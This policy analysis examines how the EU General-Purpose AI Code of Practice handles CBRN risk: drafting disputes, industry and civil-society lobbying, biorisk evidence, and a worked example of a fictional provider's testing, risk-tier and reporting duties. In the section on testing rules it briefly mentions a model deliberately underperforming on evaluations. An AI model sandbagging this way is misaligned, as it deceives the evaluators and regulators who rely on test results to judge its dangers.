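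According to the joint letter, the co-chairs' explanation of the safety section also gave a practical reason. They wanted to make compliance "as easy as possible" by building on a framework that "many companies are already using", and cited the safety policies of nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. The signatories replied that only one of the nine made a meaningful attempt to address human rights and child sexual abuse material, and that Google's and Meta's policies left out bias. Using company practice as a model would therefore bring the companies' priorities into the Code.

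This reason probably explains much of why CBRN became a mandatory entry. Large developers were already choosing to test their models for chemical and biological misuse, so the entry required them only to continue. An entry on discrimination would have required new work on a subject that brings companies complaints and lawsuits. Familiarity made CBRN easier to accept, but it does not show that the other risks matter less.

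### What "specific to high-impact capabilities" means

The chairs' main legal argument was that the Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, find three possible readings of this phrase, which have different consequences for CBRN and discrimination.

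| What has to be specific | CBRN | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| The kind of risk, which must not exist in weaker models | Excluded, because older models can also give some help | Excluded |
| The level of risk, which must be significantly higher in the most advanced models | Included if these models give attackers much more uplift | Included only if the harm grows significantly with capability |
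| The ability behind the risk, which advanced models have but need not be alone in having | Included | Included |

The strictest reading would exclude the risks the drafters most wanted to cover. Hacker and colleagues would prefer the broadest reading but concede that the middle one prevails. The Act measures high-impact capabilities by benchmarks and computing power, and the Commission's guidelines treat them as specific to the most advanced models, which excludes everyday abilities such as writing text.

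On the middle reading, the dispute about discrimination is partly factual. CDT cited research finding that as language models grew larger, they understood African-American English better but could become more prejudiced against its speakers. This is the right kind of evidence because it links the harm to scale, but it concerns one form of prejudice in one language and does not show that the most advanced models discriminate more overall.

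Other examples support the rights groups' case less than they might expect. Hacker and colleagues point to image models that produce fake nude pictures of real people. The harm is severe, but models well behind the frontier cause it, so it does not qualify as a systemic risk under the middle reading. Hacker and colleagues conclude that the Act's definition is wrong. They would let any model count as a source of systemic risk, then decide separately which providers have duties, based on cost and practicality.

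They also point out that a model can drop out of the "most advanced" category simply because a competitor releases a better one. This is as much a problem for CBRN as for discrimination, because a model that could really help someone grow a pathogen last year is no safer this year.

CDT also argued that the Act refers to reach. A biased model does more damage when thousands of firms build on it, and Recital 110 states that systemic risks grow with both capabilities and reach. But in the definition, reach is one way to show a significant effect on the EU market, and the link to high-impact capabilities is a separate condition. The chairs had the better case on the Act's wording, and the negotiators on its purpose. The negotiators knew what they had meant, but a letter written a year after Parliament's vote could not change the definition.

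### The compromise of July 2025

In the final Code, the chairs gave the rights groups part of what they had asked for. The chairs dropped the division between "selected" and "other" systemic risks, and every signatory now has to consider risks to fundamental rights when listing possible systemic risks. The chairs kept CBRN as a mandatory risk but did not restore discrimination as one.

Critics of the March draft disagree about how much this achieved. ALLAI considers its longstanding concern about the list resolved and says the Code no longer treats rights as secondary. Hacker and colleagues call the result a compromise and doubt it will lead providers to examine discrimination in practice, because the focus is clearly on the four specified risks. WITNESS, a human-rights organisation that works with video, complains in *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* that the drafters put the private sector's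 interests ahead of civil society's requests on rights.

ALLAI's view is too generous. Unlike with CBRN risk, a provider can consider discrimination, conclude that it is not a systemic risk for its model, and stop there. The change still has some effect, because the provider now has to consider the question and the AI Office can ask how it reached its answer.

### What advocacy could still change

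Recital 110 of the AI Act mentioned CBRN risks before drafting of the Code began, and the first draft included them before most civil-society groups had seen any text. Civil-society groups therefore cannot have added CBRN to the Code's list in 2024 or 2025, although those that advised governments before the G7 code of 2023 may have contributed to its inclusion earlier.

The recital also mentions harmful bias and discrimination, yet the chairs took discrimination off the mandatory list, so a mention in the recital did not guarantee a place on that list. CBRN also fitted the chairs' reading of the Act, companies already tested for it, and no civil-society group is known to have opposed it. If one of these conditions had been missing, the groups concerned with catastrophic risk might have had to defend the entry in public. Instead, they could use their limited time on other parts of the Code.

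The details were more open to influence. The recital does not settle whether the entry covers accidents, whether help to trained scientists counts, who checks a provider's tests, or who decides that a risk is acceptable. The chairs widened the entry to include accidents and help to trained scientists. A submission in the Commission's files may have prompted both changes; CDT's analysis and the joint letter asked for neither. ALLAI objected to providers deciding whether a risk is acceptable, but the chairs left that decision with providers.

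The campaign on fundamental rights gives some idea of what outside pressure could achieve. It had the support of the Act's own negotiators and a broad group of organisations, and it included a threat to have the Code rejected. The chairs then strengthened the duty to consider rights, and the timing suggests that the campaign contributed, although they have not said so. But it did not get any risk back onto the mandatory list. A few small organisations asking for different CBRN wording could hardly have forced the chairs to accept it, so if they shaped the entry, they probably did so by persuading individual drafters.

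## What companies and open-source developers objected to

Companies and their trade associations criticised the Code from the first draft to the final text, but very few objected to its coverage of chemical and biological risk. They complained about copyright, outside evaluation, paperwork and duties that they said were not in the Act. The clearest exception is Hugging Face, which runs a leading website for sharing AI models. It told the Code's chairs in late 2024 that the danger was remote and the evidence for it was poor. The evidence has improved since, but it does not settle whether the danger from the newest models is remote.

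### What industry complained about

The complaint about outside evaluation matters most for CBRN, because only specialists can judge a biological test and a company has an interest in reading its own results favourably. CCIA Europe, an association that represents large technology companies in Brussels, said in *EU’s GPAI Code* (2024) that the chairs' second draft revived "mandatory third-party assessment" after the EU's legislators had rejected it. In April 2025, eight associations from Central and Eastern Europe asked the chairs to delete the provisions on independent assessors. They argued in their paper, part of *A Code of Practice that works for Europe* (2025), that the Act does not expressly require such assessors and that giving outsiders access to unreleased models creates a security risk. Ten associations, including CCIA Europe, repeated the complaint about third parties in *Putting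 Simplification into Action* (2025). When the final text came out in July, CCIA Europe still considered the external evaluations disproportionate.

The associations were partly right about the law. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their models but does not require outside evaluators. However, Recital 114 mentions "independent external testing" as one option, so the idea was already in the Act. The security argument is only partly convincing. A thief would most like to steal a model without its safeguards, but testing it in that form shows evaluators what the model can do.

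European associations complained most often about paperwork. The German industry federation BDI, in *Risks to Europe’s Competitiveness within the General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, called the reporting and compliance burdens "highly demanding and costly", especially for industrial users of AI. Fifteen digital associations, including Germany's Bitkom and France's Numeum, welcomed the third draft as a step in the right direction but still found its reporting obligations heavy and complicated. None of these complaints was specific to CBRN, although having to document tests for four risks adds to a provider's paperwork.

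Nearly every critic also accused the chairs of going beyond the Act. Most took their examples from the copyright chapter, such as complaint procedures and rules for search engines. An unnamed representative of a non-profit told the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory that the industry's resistance to external evaluation was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". It would have been hard to accuse the chairs of going beyond the Act with the CBRN entry, because Recital 110 mentions the risk.

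A few companies and associations objected to the list of risks, but to entries other than chemical and biological risk. The eight Central and Eastern European associations complained that the list was "not rooted in scientific practice and evidence". They argued that nobody can assess harmful manipulation by testing a model alone, and that loss of control was a theoretical risk with too little evidence of real harm. They contrasted loss of control with catastrophic effects "in areas such as cybersecurity or chemical weapons", which they treated as having better evidence, though they did not cite that evidence or mention biology.

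In confidential papers for the member states, Google and Microsoft used identical wording to ask that large-scale illegal discrimination become an optional risk, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. The chairs made that change in the third draft, giving legal and practical reasons. The papers may also have influenced them, but the change alone does not show that they were decisive. Corporate Europe Observatory, which saw the papers, does not report that either company asked for CBRN to be dropped.

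### Hugging Face and the case against the list

Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2024) contains the fullest open-source argument against the entry. It is a public summary of the comments the company sent the chairs on the first draft. Hugging Face approved of much of the draft, including its general direction on transparency and copyright, but its main concern was the list of six systemic risks, which it thought favoured "remote and unlikely hazards" over harms that were already visible.

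Hugging Face criticised most of the six risks individually. It said that CBRN was one of three that depended mainly on malicious users, and that recent work had shown AI's contribution to it to be "a remote concern". It argued that manipulation depended too much on context to be usefully measured in the model itself, that loss of control lacked a clear definition, and that automated AI research could at most make other risks worse and was not itself a risk. It found cyber offence and discrimination better grounded, but doubted that developers could tie either to measurable features of a model.

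The chairs made a similar point about automated research in the second draft a week later, but they did not adopt Hugging Face's position on CBRN.

Hugging Face would have started with the effects of companies deploying immature models widely. One example was faulty AI-written code bringing down critical systems, as a failure at the security company CrowdStrike had recently done without AI. Another was a model that summarises people's histories to help an authority decide on their unemployment benefits. Unlike CCIA Europe, Hugging Face wanted outsiders to have a larger role. Independent researchers would define and study the risks, perhaps coordinated by the Act's scientific panel, while developers supplied information and applied the findings.

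Hugging Face also explained the list by noting that several large developers had already published safety policies on these subjects, so the chairs could expect them to agree to the same categories. It thought this was unfair to everyone else, because smaller developers rely on shared methods, which are hard to build for a risk on which scientists disagree. A large company can pay for its own tests, whether or not they reduce any danger.

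The explanation has held up well, because the co-chairs later cited companies' safety policies as a reason for their approach. The argument about cost is weaker, because the chairs wrote the safety chapter for a handful of large providers. A volunteer group that trains a small open model has no CBRN duty under the Code. The burden would fall on a developer that is both large and open, as Meta was at the time.

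Hugging Face quoted the Act selectively. It cited Recital 110 on major accidents and disruptions of critical sectors but left out the recital's mention of CBRN risks. A remote risk can also deserve a high place on a list of risks if it would cause enough harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a serious outage has a 10 per cent chance of happening in a year and causes one unit of harm, while a biological attack has a 0.1 per cent chance and causes a thousand units. The expected harm is 0.1 units for the outage and 1 unit for the attack. But this argument depends on a defensible estimate of the attack's probability, and Hugging Face's complaint was that developers built their scenarios without outside scrutiny or testable claims.

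At least one civil-society group shared this doubt about evidence. In its comments on the first draft, CDT (2024) objected that the list concentrated on severe risks whose likelihood was unclear, such as CBRN and cyber offence. It asked the chairs to prioritise "more immediate and evidenced risks to fundamental rights". By March 2025 CDT was arguing mainly for discrimination to be put back on the list, and participants in the public debate about the Code had largely stopped discussing the evidence for CBRN risks.

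Critics hardly discussed the further difficulty that open models pose for CBRN risk. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can run a copy and try to train the safeguards away. If the model turns out to give dangerous help, the developer cannot withdraw the copies. The Central and Eastern European associations called the third draft "impractical for open-source models" because of how it handled phased release and responsibility for later use. Agence Europe's *Meta says future European AI Code of Practice is “infeasible”* (2025) reports that Meta also complained of "unnecessary hurdles" for Western open-source models. Both had a point about practicality, because a provider cannot monitor people who run their own copies. But for the same reason, testing for biological misuse before release matters more for an open model than for one that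 stays on the company's servers.

### The letter asking for a delay

On 3 July 2025, a week before the Code came out, heads of European companies asked the Commission for a two-year "clock-stop" on the Act's main obligations for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. In their letter, published on the website of the EU AI Champions Initiative, they complained of "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex EU regulations" but did not mention CBRN or any other specific risk.

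*Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act* (Kroet, 2025) gives the number of signatories as more than 40, and heise online's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation* gives it as 46 heads of companies, forums and associations. The copy on the initiative's website has 58 names, so others probably joined later. The signatories include the heads of Airbus, ASML, BNP Paribas, Mercedes-Benz and Philips. Most of these companies use AI models rather than train large ones.

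Two signatories, Arthur Mensch of Mistral and Robin Rombach of Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators, develop general-purpose models. Mistral had lobbied against duties on such models in 2023. The heads of Owkin, which uses AI to study disease, and Cradle, which uses it to design proteins, also signed, but the letter mentions life sciences only as an industry that AI will change.

The letter did not discuss CBRN risk, but a delay would have postponed the legal duty to assess it to August 2027, along with the other obligations. The Czech Republic also wanted a delay of at least two years, and Poland had raised a possible pause in the Council in June, according to IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance. The Commission kept to its timetable for general-purpose models.

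### Who signed and who refused

Meta had announced its opposition early. Joel Kaplan, its head of global policy, said in Brussels on 4 February 2025 that Meta would not sign the draft as it stood because some of its rules were "frankly, unworkable" (Kroet, 2025, *Meta top official warns penalising US companies will not make EU competitive*). The same month, Google's Kent Walker called the Code a "step in the wrong direction" (Nover, *Silicon Valley and Washington push back against Europe*). Meta never signed the Code, although Google eventually did.

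Kaplan announced the refusal on 18 July, eight days after the final text. He gave two reasons, "legal uncertainties for model developers" and measures that went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). He did not say which measures he meant. In the fuller text of his post, reproduced by the law firm UGGC Avocats, he also cites the letter asking for a delay but does not mention weapons or biology. In another version, quoted by TipRanks, he names Bosch, Siemens and SAP among the letter's signatories. None of the three is on the initiative's list, though Siemens Energy, a separate company, is.

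Nothing in Kaplan's statement suggests that Meta refused to sign because of the CBRN entry. Meta's safety policy of February 2025 already covered chemical and biological risks. Meta remains bound by Article 55, like any other provider that does not sign.

OpenAI had announced that it would sign if the AI Board approved the text. In *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*, it said the Code reinforced measures it had already taken, and pointed to its Preparedness Framework, the internal policy under which it tests for biological, chemical and other capabilities. It asked for simpler rules for European start-ups but did not ask for fewer risks to assess. Google's *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* lists three remaining concerns: departures from EU copyright law, steps that slow approvals, and requirements that expose trade secrets. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said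 in July that his company would probably sign, according to a Reuters story in China Daily (2025).

xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the CBRN entry. The company said that part of the Act and the Code "promotes AI safety" but that other parts were "profoundly detrimental to innovation", and it called the copyright provisions over-reach, as The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports. This choice is probably the best single piece of evidence about what companies minded. A company that disliked most of the Code, and was free to sign none of it, accepted the chapter on catastrophic risk.

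By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, IBM, Aleph Alpha and both model developers that had asked for a delay. Meta and Hugging Face were not on the list. Hugging Face's absence is less significant than Meta's because Hugging Face is known mainly for hosting other developers' models.

| Organisation | Main public complaints | On CBRN | Signed |
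|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Copyright, slower approvals, trade secrets | Raised no objection | Yes |
| Microsoft | Duties beyond the Act | Raised no objection | Yes |
| OpenAI | Complexity for start-ups | Accepted; already had its own tests | Yes |
| Mistral | Timing and overlapping rules | Did not mention it | Yes |
| xAI | Copyright, harm to innovation | Accepted, with the rest of the safety chapter | Safety chapter only |
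| Meta | Legal uncertainty, duties beyond the Act, open models | Did not mention it | No |
| CCIA Europe | Outside evaluation, copyright, trade secrets | Did not mention it | Not a provider |
| Eight Central and Eastern European associations | Outside assessors, manipulation, loss of control | Treated chemical weapons as better evidenced | Not providers |
| Hugging Face | Speculative risks, burden on small developers | Contested it | No |

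The table covers only public statements and the leaked papers that journalists and campaigners have described. A company could have objected to the CBRN entry in unpublished workshop discussions or feedback forms, but any such objection failed, because the entry grew.

### The complaint about privileged access

There is fairly strong evidence that the Commission gave providers a better chance than others to shape the text. In an April 2025 investigation based on interviews with participants and lobbying papers, Corporate Europe Observatory and its German partner LobbyControl found that 15 American companies, nearly half of all those invited, were on the reported list for the workshops between providers and chairs. Mistral and Hugging Face were also on it, so Hugging Face, the open-source critic of the Code's risk list, had the same access as Google.

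About 350 other organisations took part under much tighter limits. In the large online meetings, they had to submit questions beforehand through a polling tool, where other participants voted on them. They could not unmute themselves or write comments, and could react to speakers only with emojis. According to the investigators' sources, they did not receive the promised minutes of the provider workshops. The chairs held one workshop for civil society, after the third draft. A participant from ARTICLE 19 said the chairs told attendees that only minor changes were still possible.

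The Commission rejected the charge. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants could engage "through the same channels" (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). This conflicts with the Commission's earlier explanation that providers were invited to dedicated workshops with the chairs because they were the Code's "main addressees". That is a reasonable ground for treating them differently, and a better answer to the charge than denying the difference. Google made the opposite complaint, telling the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers.

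The AI Office had hired Wavestone, Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, as outside consultants. According to the investigators' sources, the consultants prepared meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafting. Wavestone had a contract with Microsoft to help French companies adopt its AI assistant, and Intellera belongs to Accenture, which sells AI services. Google, Meta and Microsoft are paying members of the think tank. Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reports that the campaigners' complaint to the Ombudswoman relied on the Commission's own tender rules, which excluded contractors with conflicting interests. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the campaigners consulted, thought such ties could be a political problem but were not automatically a conflict of interest.

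The allegations continued in June 2025, when Nemitz and Oueslati, in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, accused the Commission of giving a few leading American companies privileged access in the last stage. According to IAPP, when the final text appeared, a group of MEPs alleged that the Commission had allowed late changes that weakened public transparency and risk assessment. One of them, Brando Benifei, who had helped negotiate the Act, also said that providers had "obtained important concessions" and so had no excuse for not following the Code.

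The companies' access probably did affect the Code, most visibly on copyright and discrimination. But the CBRN entry became more demanding, and its final version gives a provider more to assess than the December version did. Companies with that much access could have resisted this change, so either they did not mind it or the chairs overruled them.

### How thin the evidence was

The fullest version of Hugging Face's doubt about CBRN is in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a paper Peppin and colleagues presented in 2025 at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. An earlier version appeared in December 2024, shortly before Hugging Face's post, and may be the "recent work" the post referred to. The team included staff of Cohere, which later signed the Code, and Anka Reuel, one of the Code's vice-chairs. So at least one of the nine people who wrote the safety chapter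 knew the sceptical case well.

Peppin and colleagues argued that any claim that AI increases biological risk needs a plausible account of how the harm would occur and a sound way to test it. They examined two such accounts, one in which a language model gives someone information and helps them plan, and another in which a specialised biological tool helps someone design a new agent. They found that the research on both was young, often speculative, and limited in its methods and openness. They concluded that the models of the time did not appear to pose an immediate risk, and called for more rigorous studies.

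The review by Peppin and colleagues shows that confident claims about uplift went beyond the evidence. It covers studies of earlier models, so it cannot show that later ones are safe. It is also a poor argument against the Code's entry on CBRN risk, which requires signatories to assess the risk, not to assume that it is high. Peppin and colleagues had themselves asked for better assessment.

Hong and colleagues published a much better test in February 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025 they randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either language models or only the internet. The tasks together approximated the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. On the main measure, 5.2 per cent of participants with language models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those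 with only the internet.

Those percentages correspond to about four people in one group and five in the other, so the difference means nothing. More importantly, most novices in both groups failed, which suggests that practical skill was still a serious obstacle in 2025. This result is also evidence against treating a high score on a written biology test as proof that a model can turn a beginner into a competent laboratory worker.

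But the trial does not rule out a substantial effect. A rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 9 percentage points worse with a model to about 6 points better. The upper end would nearly double the success rate, from 6.6 to almost 13 per cent. The team would have needed roughly 320 people in each group, about four times as many as it had, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true doubling. There were also signs of a small benefit. Participants with a model did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and the team estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the range of uncertainty included no benefit.

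The trial also tested only one part of the risk formula n × p × h, namely whether a model raises a novice's chance of success (p). It did not test whether models lead more people to try (n) or help a trained scientist cause greater harm (h). Participants had limited time and used models from mid-2025, and both the models and people's skill in using them have changed since.

Developers' own reports suggest that concern has shifted towards misuse by experts. In June 2026, Anthropic published *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, which describes the models' tests and safeguards. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. Both judgements concern people with skills and money, whom Hong and colleagues did not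 study, so the system card does not contradict the trial.

This evidence is weaker in one respect, because Anthropic designed the tests, chose the threshold and judged the result. A company has reasons to play down a danger that might delay a release, and may also have reasons to emphasise one that makes its model look powerful. An outside evaluator with access to the same model could check Anthropic's judgement, but the trade associations wanted the chairs to remove that kind of scrutiny. The evidence on novices still lacks a larger laboratory trial with 2026 models, which nobody appears to have published.

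## What the final Code makes a provider do about CBRN risk

A provider that signs the Safety and Security chapter must test its models for CBRN risk, compare the results with limits it chooses, and send the AI Office its reasons for releasing them. The chapter sets the order of this work and how well the provider must do it, but not the level of danger at which the provider must stop. By early December 2026, four months after enforcement began, the AI Office had taken no publicly known action specifically about chemical or biological risk.

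The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* contains ten commitments, illustrated here with an invented company, Tarn, and invented test scores. Tarn has signed the chapter and already sells one of the most advanced models in the EU. It is about to release a successor with more biological knowledge. On a virology test where human specialists average 45 per cent, the old model scored 36 per cent and the new one scores 47 per cent.

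### Reduced duties for similar models

Under Commitment 1, Tarn already has a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how Tarn assesses risk, which levels of risk it recognises and which safeguards go with each. The framework also names trigger points, such as a stage of training or an amount of computing power, at which Tarn runs short tests. Tarn chooses the trigger points but has to justify them. One of these tests revealed the higher score, so Tarn has reason to test in more depth. Either way, it must complete a full assessment before it puts the model on the market.

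Tarn could save a good deal of work if the new model counted as "similarly safe or safer" than the old one under Appendix 2. For CBRN risk, it would have to meet three conditions:

- Tarn foresees no materially different way in which the new model could contribute to an attack or accident.
- The new model scores no higher than the old one, within a negligible margin of error, on short tests of general ability and of CBRN knowledge.
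- Tarn knows of no other difference, such as weaker safeguards, that would materially raise the risk.

The claim fails on the second condition. Appendix 2 lets a provider disregard minor increases in ability that do not materially raise the risk, but Tarn could hardly call a rise from 36 to 47 minor when the model now outperforms the specialists.

If the claim had succeeded, Tarn could have skipped the outside evaluation of CBRN risk and would not have had to give outside evaluators free access to the model after release. It would still have had to assess the risk itself and explain the comparison to the AI Office. Reducing the requirements this way is sensible for a cheaper or smaller version of an existing model.

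The rule is less convincing in two respects. First, a model that was on the market before the Code appeared on 10 July 2025 can serve as the reference even if nobody has assessed it under the Code, as long as the provider knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. Second, small increases can add up, because Appendix 2 does not expressly prevent a provider from using each successor as the reference for the next. Five successors, each two points better than the last, would take the virology score from 36 to 46.

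A reference model can also lose its status, for example because new evidence shows it is more dangerous than its provider thought. The provider then has six months to find another reference or complete the work it skipped. Six months is a long time if the new evidence is about the model helping someone work with a pathogen.

### Scenarios and tests

Commitment 2 requires Tarn to identify its model's systemic risks. These must include CBRN, which is on the mandatory list in Appendix 1.4. Tarn then has to write scenarios in which the risk could materialise, but it decides how many to write and in how much detail. A thorough set might include a newcomer who wants to grow a known pathogen, a trained scientist who wants to make an attack worse, and well-meaning laboratory staff who have an accident after following bad advice. The chapter does not require a separate scenario for each of the four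 hazards, so Tarn could write ten pages on biology and one paragraph on radiological material.

Under Commitment 3, Tarn must collect background information, test the model, work out how harm could occur, estimate its probability and severity, and keep monitoring the model after release. The chapter lists question sets, red-teaming and human uplift studies as examples of tests but does not require any of them. The tests must be at least "state of the art", which the chapter's glossary defines as going beyond best practice. They must also include open-ended exploration, because a fixed set of questions can miss an ability that nobody thought to ask about.

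Appendix 3 has stricter rules on how to test. Evaluators have to bring out the model's full ability and guard against a model that deliberately underperforms. They must be at least as skilled at this as the attackers in Tarn's scenarios. If Tarn's only scenario is a lone beginner typing questions, ordinary prompting may be enough. If the scenario is a well-funded group that can retrain the model or connect it to specialised software, the evaluators have to try those things too. Tarn therefore influences how hard the test will be through its choice of scenarios.

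Appendix 3.4 requires the evaluation team to combine technical expertise with knowledge of the risk. It gives three indicative qualifications:

- a doctorate, recognised publications or equivalent experience relevant to the risk
- having designed a published evaluation method for the risk that is peer-reviewed or widely used
- three years' work in a directly relevant field

Any one of these can be enough for an individual. A computer scientist who designed a widely used biology test would qualify without having worked in a laboratory, although the team would still need people who know the subject. Because the Code treats CBRN as a single risk, a team with a good virologist and no chemist could also claim to be qualified. The AI Office could object that such a team lacks the relevant knowledge for half of the entry, but the text does not settle the point.

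The team must have enough computing power and time, and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The appendix gives 20 business days as appropriate for most tests, which is enough for question sets and some red-teaming. A laboratory trial with novices, like the one Hong and colleagues ran in the summer of 2025, takes far more preparation, so Tarn would probably rely on written tests and expert red-teaming.

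Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, because it does not count as similarly safe. Tarn can go ahead without them only if it searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Few organisations can test a model for biological misuse, and some of them work for the AI Office, so companies may need this exception more often for CBRN than for cyber offence.

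Finally, Tarn has to estimate the risk. Under the chapter, it may give either a probability and a number of casualties or a table entry such as "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high". Two companies could therefore test equally dangerous models and report results that nobody can compare.

### How much risk is acceptable

Commitment 4 gives the provider its widest discretion. Tarn must define measurable risk tiers for CBRN in its framework, based on what the model can do, and there must always be at least one tier that the model has not reached. It could use other criteria for a risk outside Appendix 1.4 if tiers did not suit that risk, but not for CBRN. The chapter does not specify a number of deaths, a degree of uplift or a test score at which any tier must begin.

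Suppose Tarn's first tier covers models that give people with basic training significant help in making a known agent, and its second covers models that help specialists cause more harm than they otherwise could. Tarn uses a score of 50 per cent on the virology test as part of the threshold for the first tier. The new model scored 47 per cent, just below that.

Tarn must also apply a safety margin, because a test can understate a model's ability, users may later find ways to get more out of the model, and safeguards can fail. Tarn would treat a score of 47 as reaching the tier, and would need stronger safeguards, if the margin were five points but not if it were two. The chapter requires a margin "appropriate for the systemic risk" but leaves its size to Tarn.

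Tarn may still release a model that reaches a tier if it determines that the risk is acceptable with its safeguards in place. Otherwise, it must hold the model back, restrict it or improve the safeguards, and then assess the risk again. The chapter does not forbid Tarn from moving the first tier to 55, but Tarn would have to record the change and its reasons, and send the AI Office the unredacted new framework within five business days of approving it.

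The largest companies already had thresholds of this kind. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework had two for biology and chemistry. A model reached "High" if it gave people with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat, and "Critical" if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one or could itself complete the whole process without human intervention. Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, reports that shortly before enforcement began, OpenAI set out how its safety work fits the Code.

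Anthropic's thresholds make a similar distinction, with CB-1 for known chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5 reaches CB-1 but not CB-2. Under the Code, Anthropic therefore needs the safeguards its framework attaches to CB-1, and CB-2 can serve as the tier the model has not reached. If a later model reached CB-2, Anthropic would have to define another tier above it.

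Both companies' lower thresholds roughly match the Code's wording on lower barriers, and their upper thresholds roughly match its wording on greater impact. But the Code's entry also covers accidents, which a threshold about weapons can miss. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework also set no thresholds for nuclear and radiological risk, which it treated as a subject for further research. A company could argue that it needs tiers only for CBRN as a whole, since the chapter requires tiers for each systemic risk and CBRN counts as one.

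The upper threshold also leaves room for judgement. Anthropic placed Mythos 5 below CB-2 even though the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers without its safeguards. The Code's CBRN entry covers any significant increase in an attack's potential impact, whether or not the weapon is novel. A regulator could accept where Anthropic set the threshold and still ask which safeguards address help that falls below it.

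### Safeguards and medical research

Tarn decides to treat the first tier as reached. Under Commitment 5 it then needs safeguards that withstand attempts to get round them. The chapter's examples include filtering the model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse certain requests, and giving access only to vetted users at first. Tarn chooses the combination, but the combination has to suit the way Tarn releases the model. For example, an output filter on Tarn's servers is useless once people can download the model and run it without the filter.

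A broad filter could refuse almost every question about viruses, including those from hospitals and vaccine developers. The recital on innovation encourages more targeted methods, so Tarn might block a narrower range of requests and answer more questions from vetted researchers.

The recital has little force by itself. It does not commit Tarn to measuring how many legitimate questions its filter refuses, or to keeping that number below a limit. Tarn breaks the Code if its safeguards are too weak to make the risk acceptable, but probably not if they are needlessly broad. Tarn's main reason to avoid overly broad safeguards is commercial, since researchers will not pay for a model that refuses to help them.

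Tarn also has to show that its safeguards work. Appendix 3.3 requires it to test them under attack, more thoroughly where its decision to release depends on them, but does not set a pass mark. Sudarshan and Righetti (2026), in *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, found no agreed way to judge whether safeguards against biological misuse are effective, compare them across models, or decide how they should strengthen as models improve.

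Commitment 6 requires Tarn to protect its model from theft. A thief who copied the version without safeguards would have everything Tarn's filters withhold. The chapter is more specific about security than about most subjects. Tarn's security measures must account for at least insiders and a criminal group roughly as capable as ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. Tarn must also encrypt the model's weights, limit who can access them and keep a register of every copy.

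Whether Tarn must also withstand a state's intelligence service depends on which other attackers it expects. This choice matters for CBRN because a state would be well placed to use a model that helps experts more than beginners. A provider is exempt from Commitment 6 if its model is less capable than one that anybody can download. The chapter does not specify whether to compare the models' general ability or their ability in biology, so a model's particular strength in biology could be overlooked.

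### What the AI Office receives

Under Commitment 7, Tarn has to write a Model Report explaining why the risk is acceptable and what would make that conclusion wrong. The report contains the test results, how they compare with human scores, the safeguards and their limitations, and any available reports from outside evaluators. For each relevant test, Tarn must include at least five randomly chosen samples of the evaluators' inputs and the model's responses, so that the AI Office can check whether Tarn has interpreted its scores correctly. Samples from a biology test may be hazardous, so Tarn can send them through a secure channel that the AI Office specifies.

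Tarn may redact the report only where a national security law requires it. This could matter for tests that involve classified nuclear information, which an American company might be unable to share with a European regulator.

Tarn sends the AI Office the report by the day the model goes on the market. It can take up to 15 business days longer if the Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it sends an interim version without delay. The Office does not approve the model before release, so if it thinks Tarn has misjudged the risk, it will usually have to act while people are already using the model. For a provider's most capable models, updates to the report are normally due every six months, and sooner if something materially undermines the original reasoning.

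Under Commitment 10, Tarn publishes only a summary of the report, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. It can leave out commercially sensitive details and anything that would weaken its safeguards.

Commitment 8 requires Tarn to decide who is responsible for all this. One simple way to comply is for a board committee to oversee the risk, the heads of research and product to manage it, and an executive outside those departments to monitor them. The company also needs someone, such as an internal auditor, to check that the arrangement works. The chapter does not require a biosecurity officer, or anyone in senior management who knows the subject. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offers a checklist for dividing these responsibilities. It concentrates on that part of Commitment 8 because it found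 that part most in need of clarification.

### When something goes wrong

Under Commitment 9, Tarn has to report serious incidents that its model led to, directly or indirectly. The deadline depends on the harm and runs from the day Tarn knows or reasonably suspects that the model was involved.

| Type of harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
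| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

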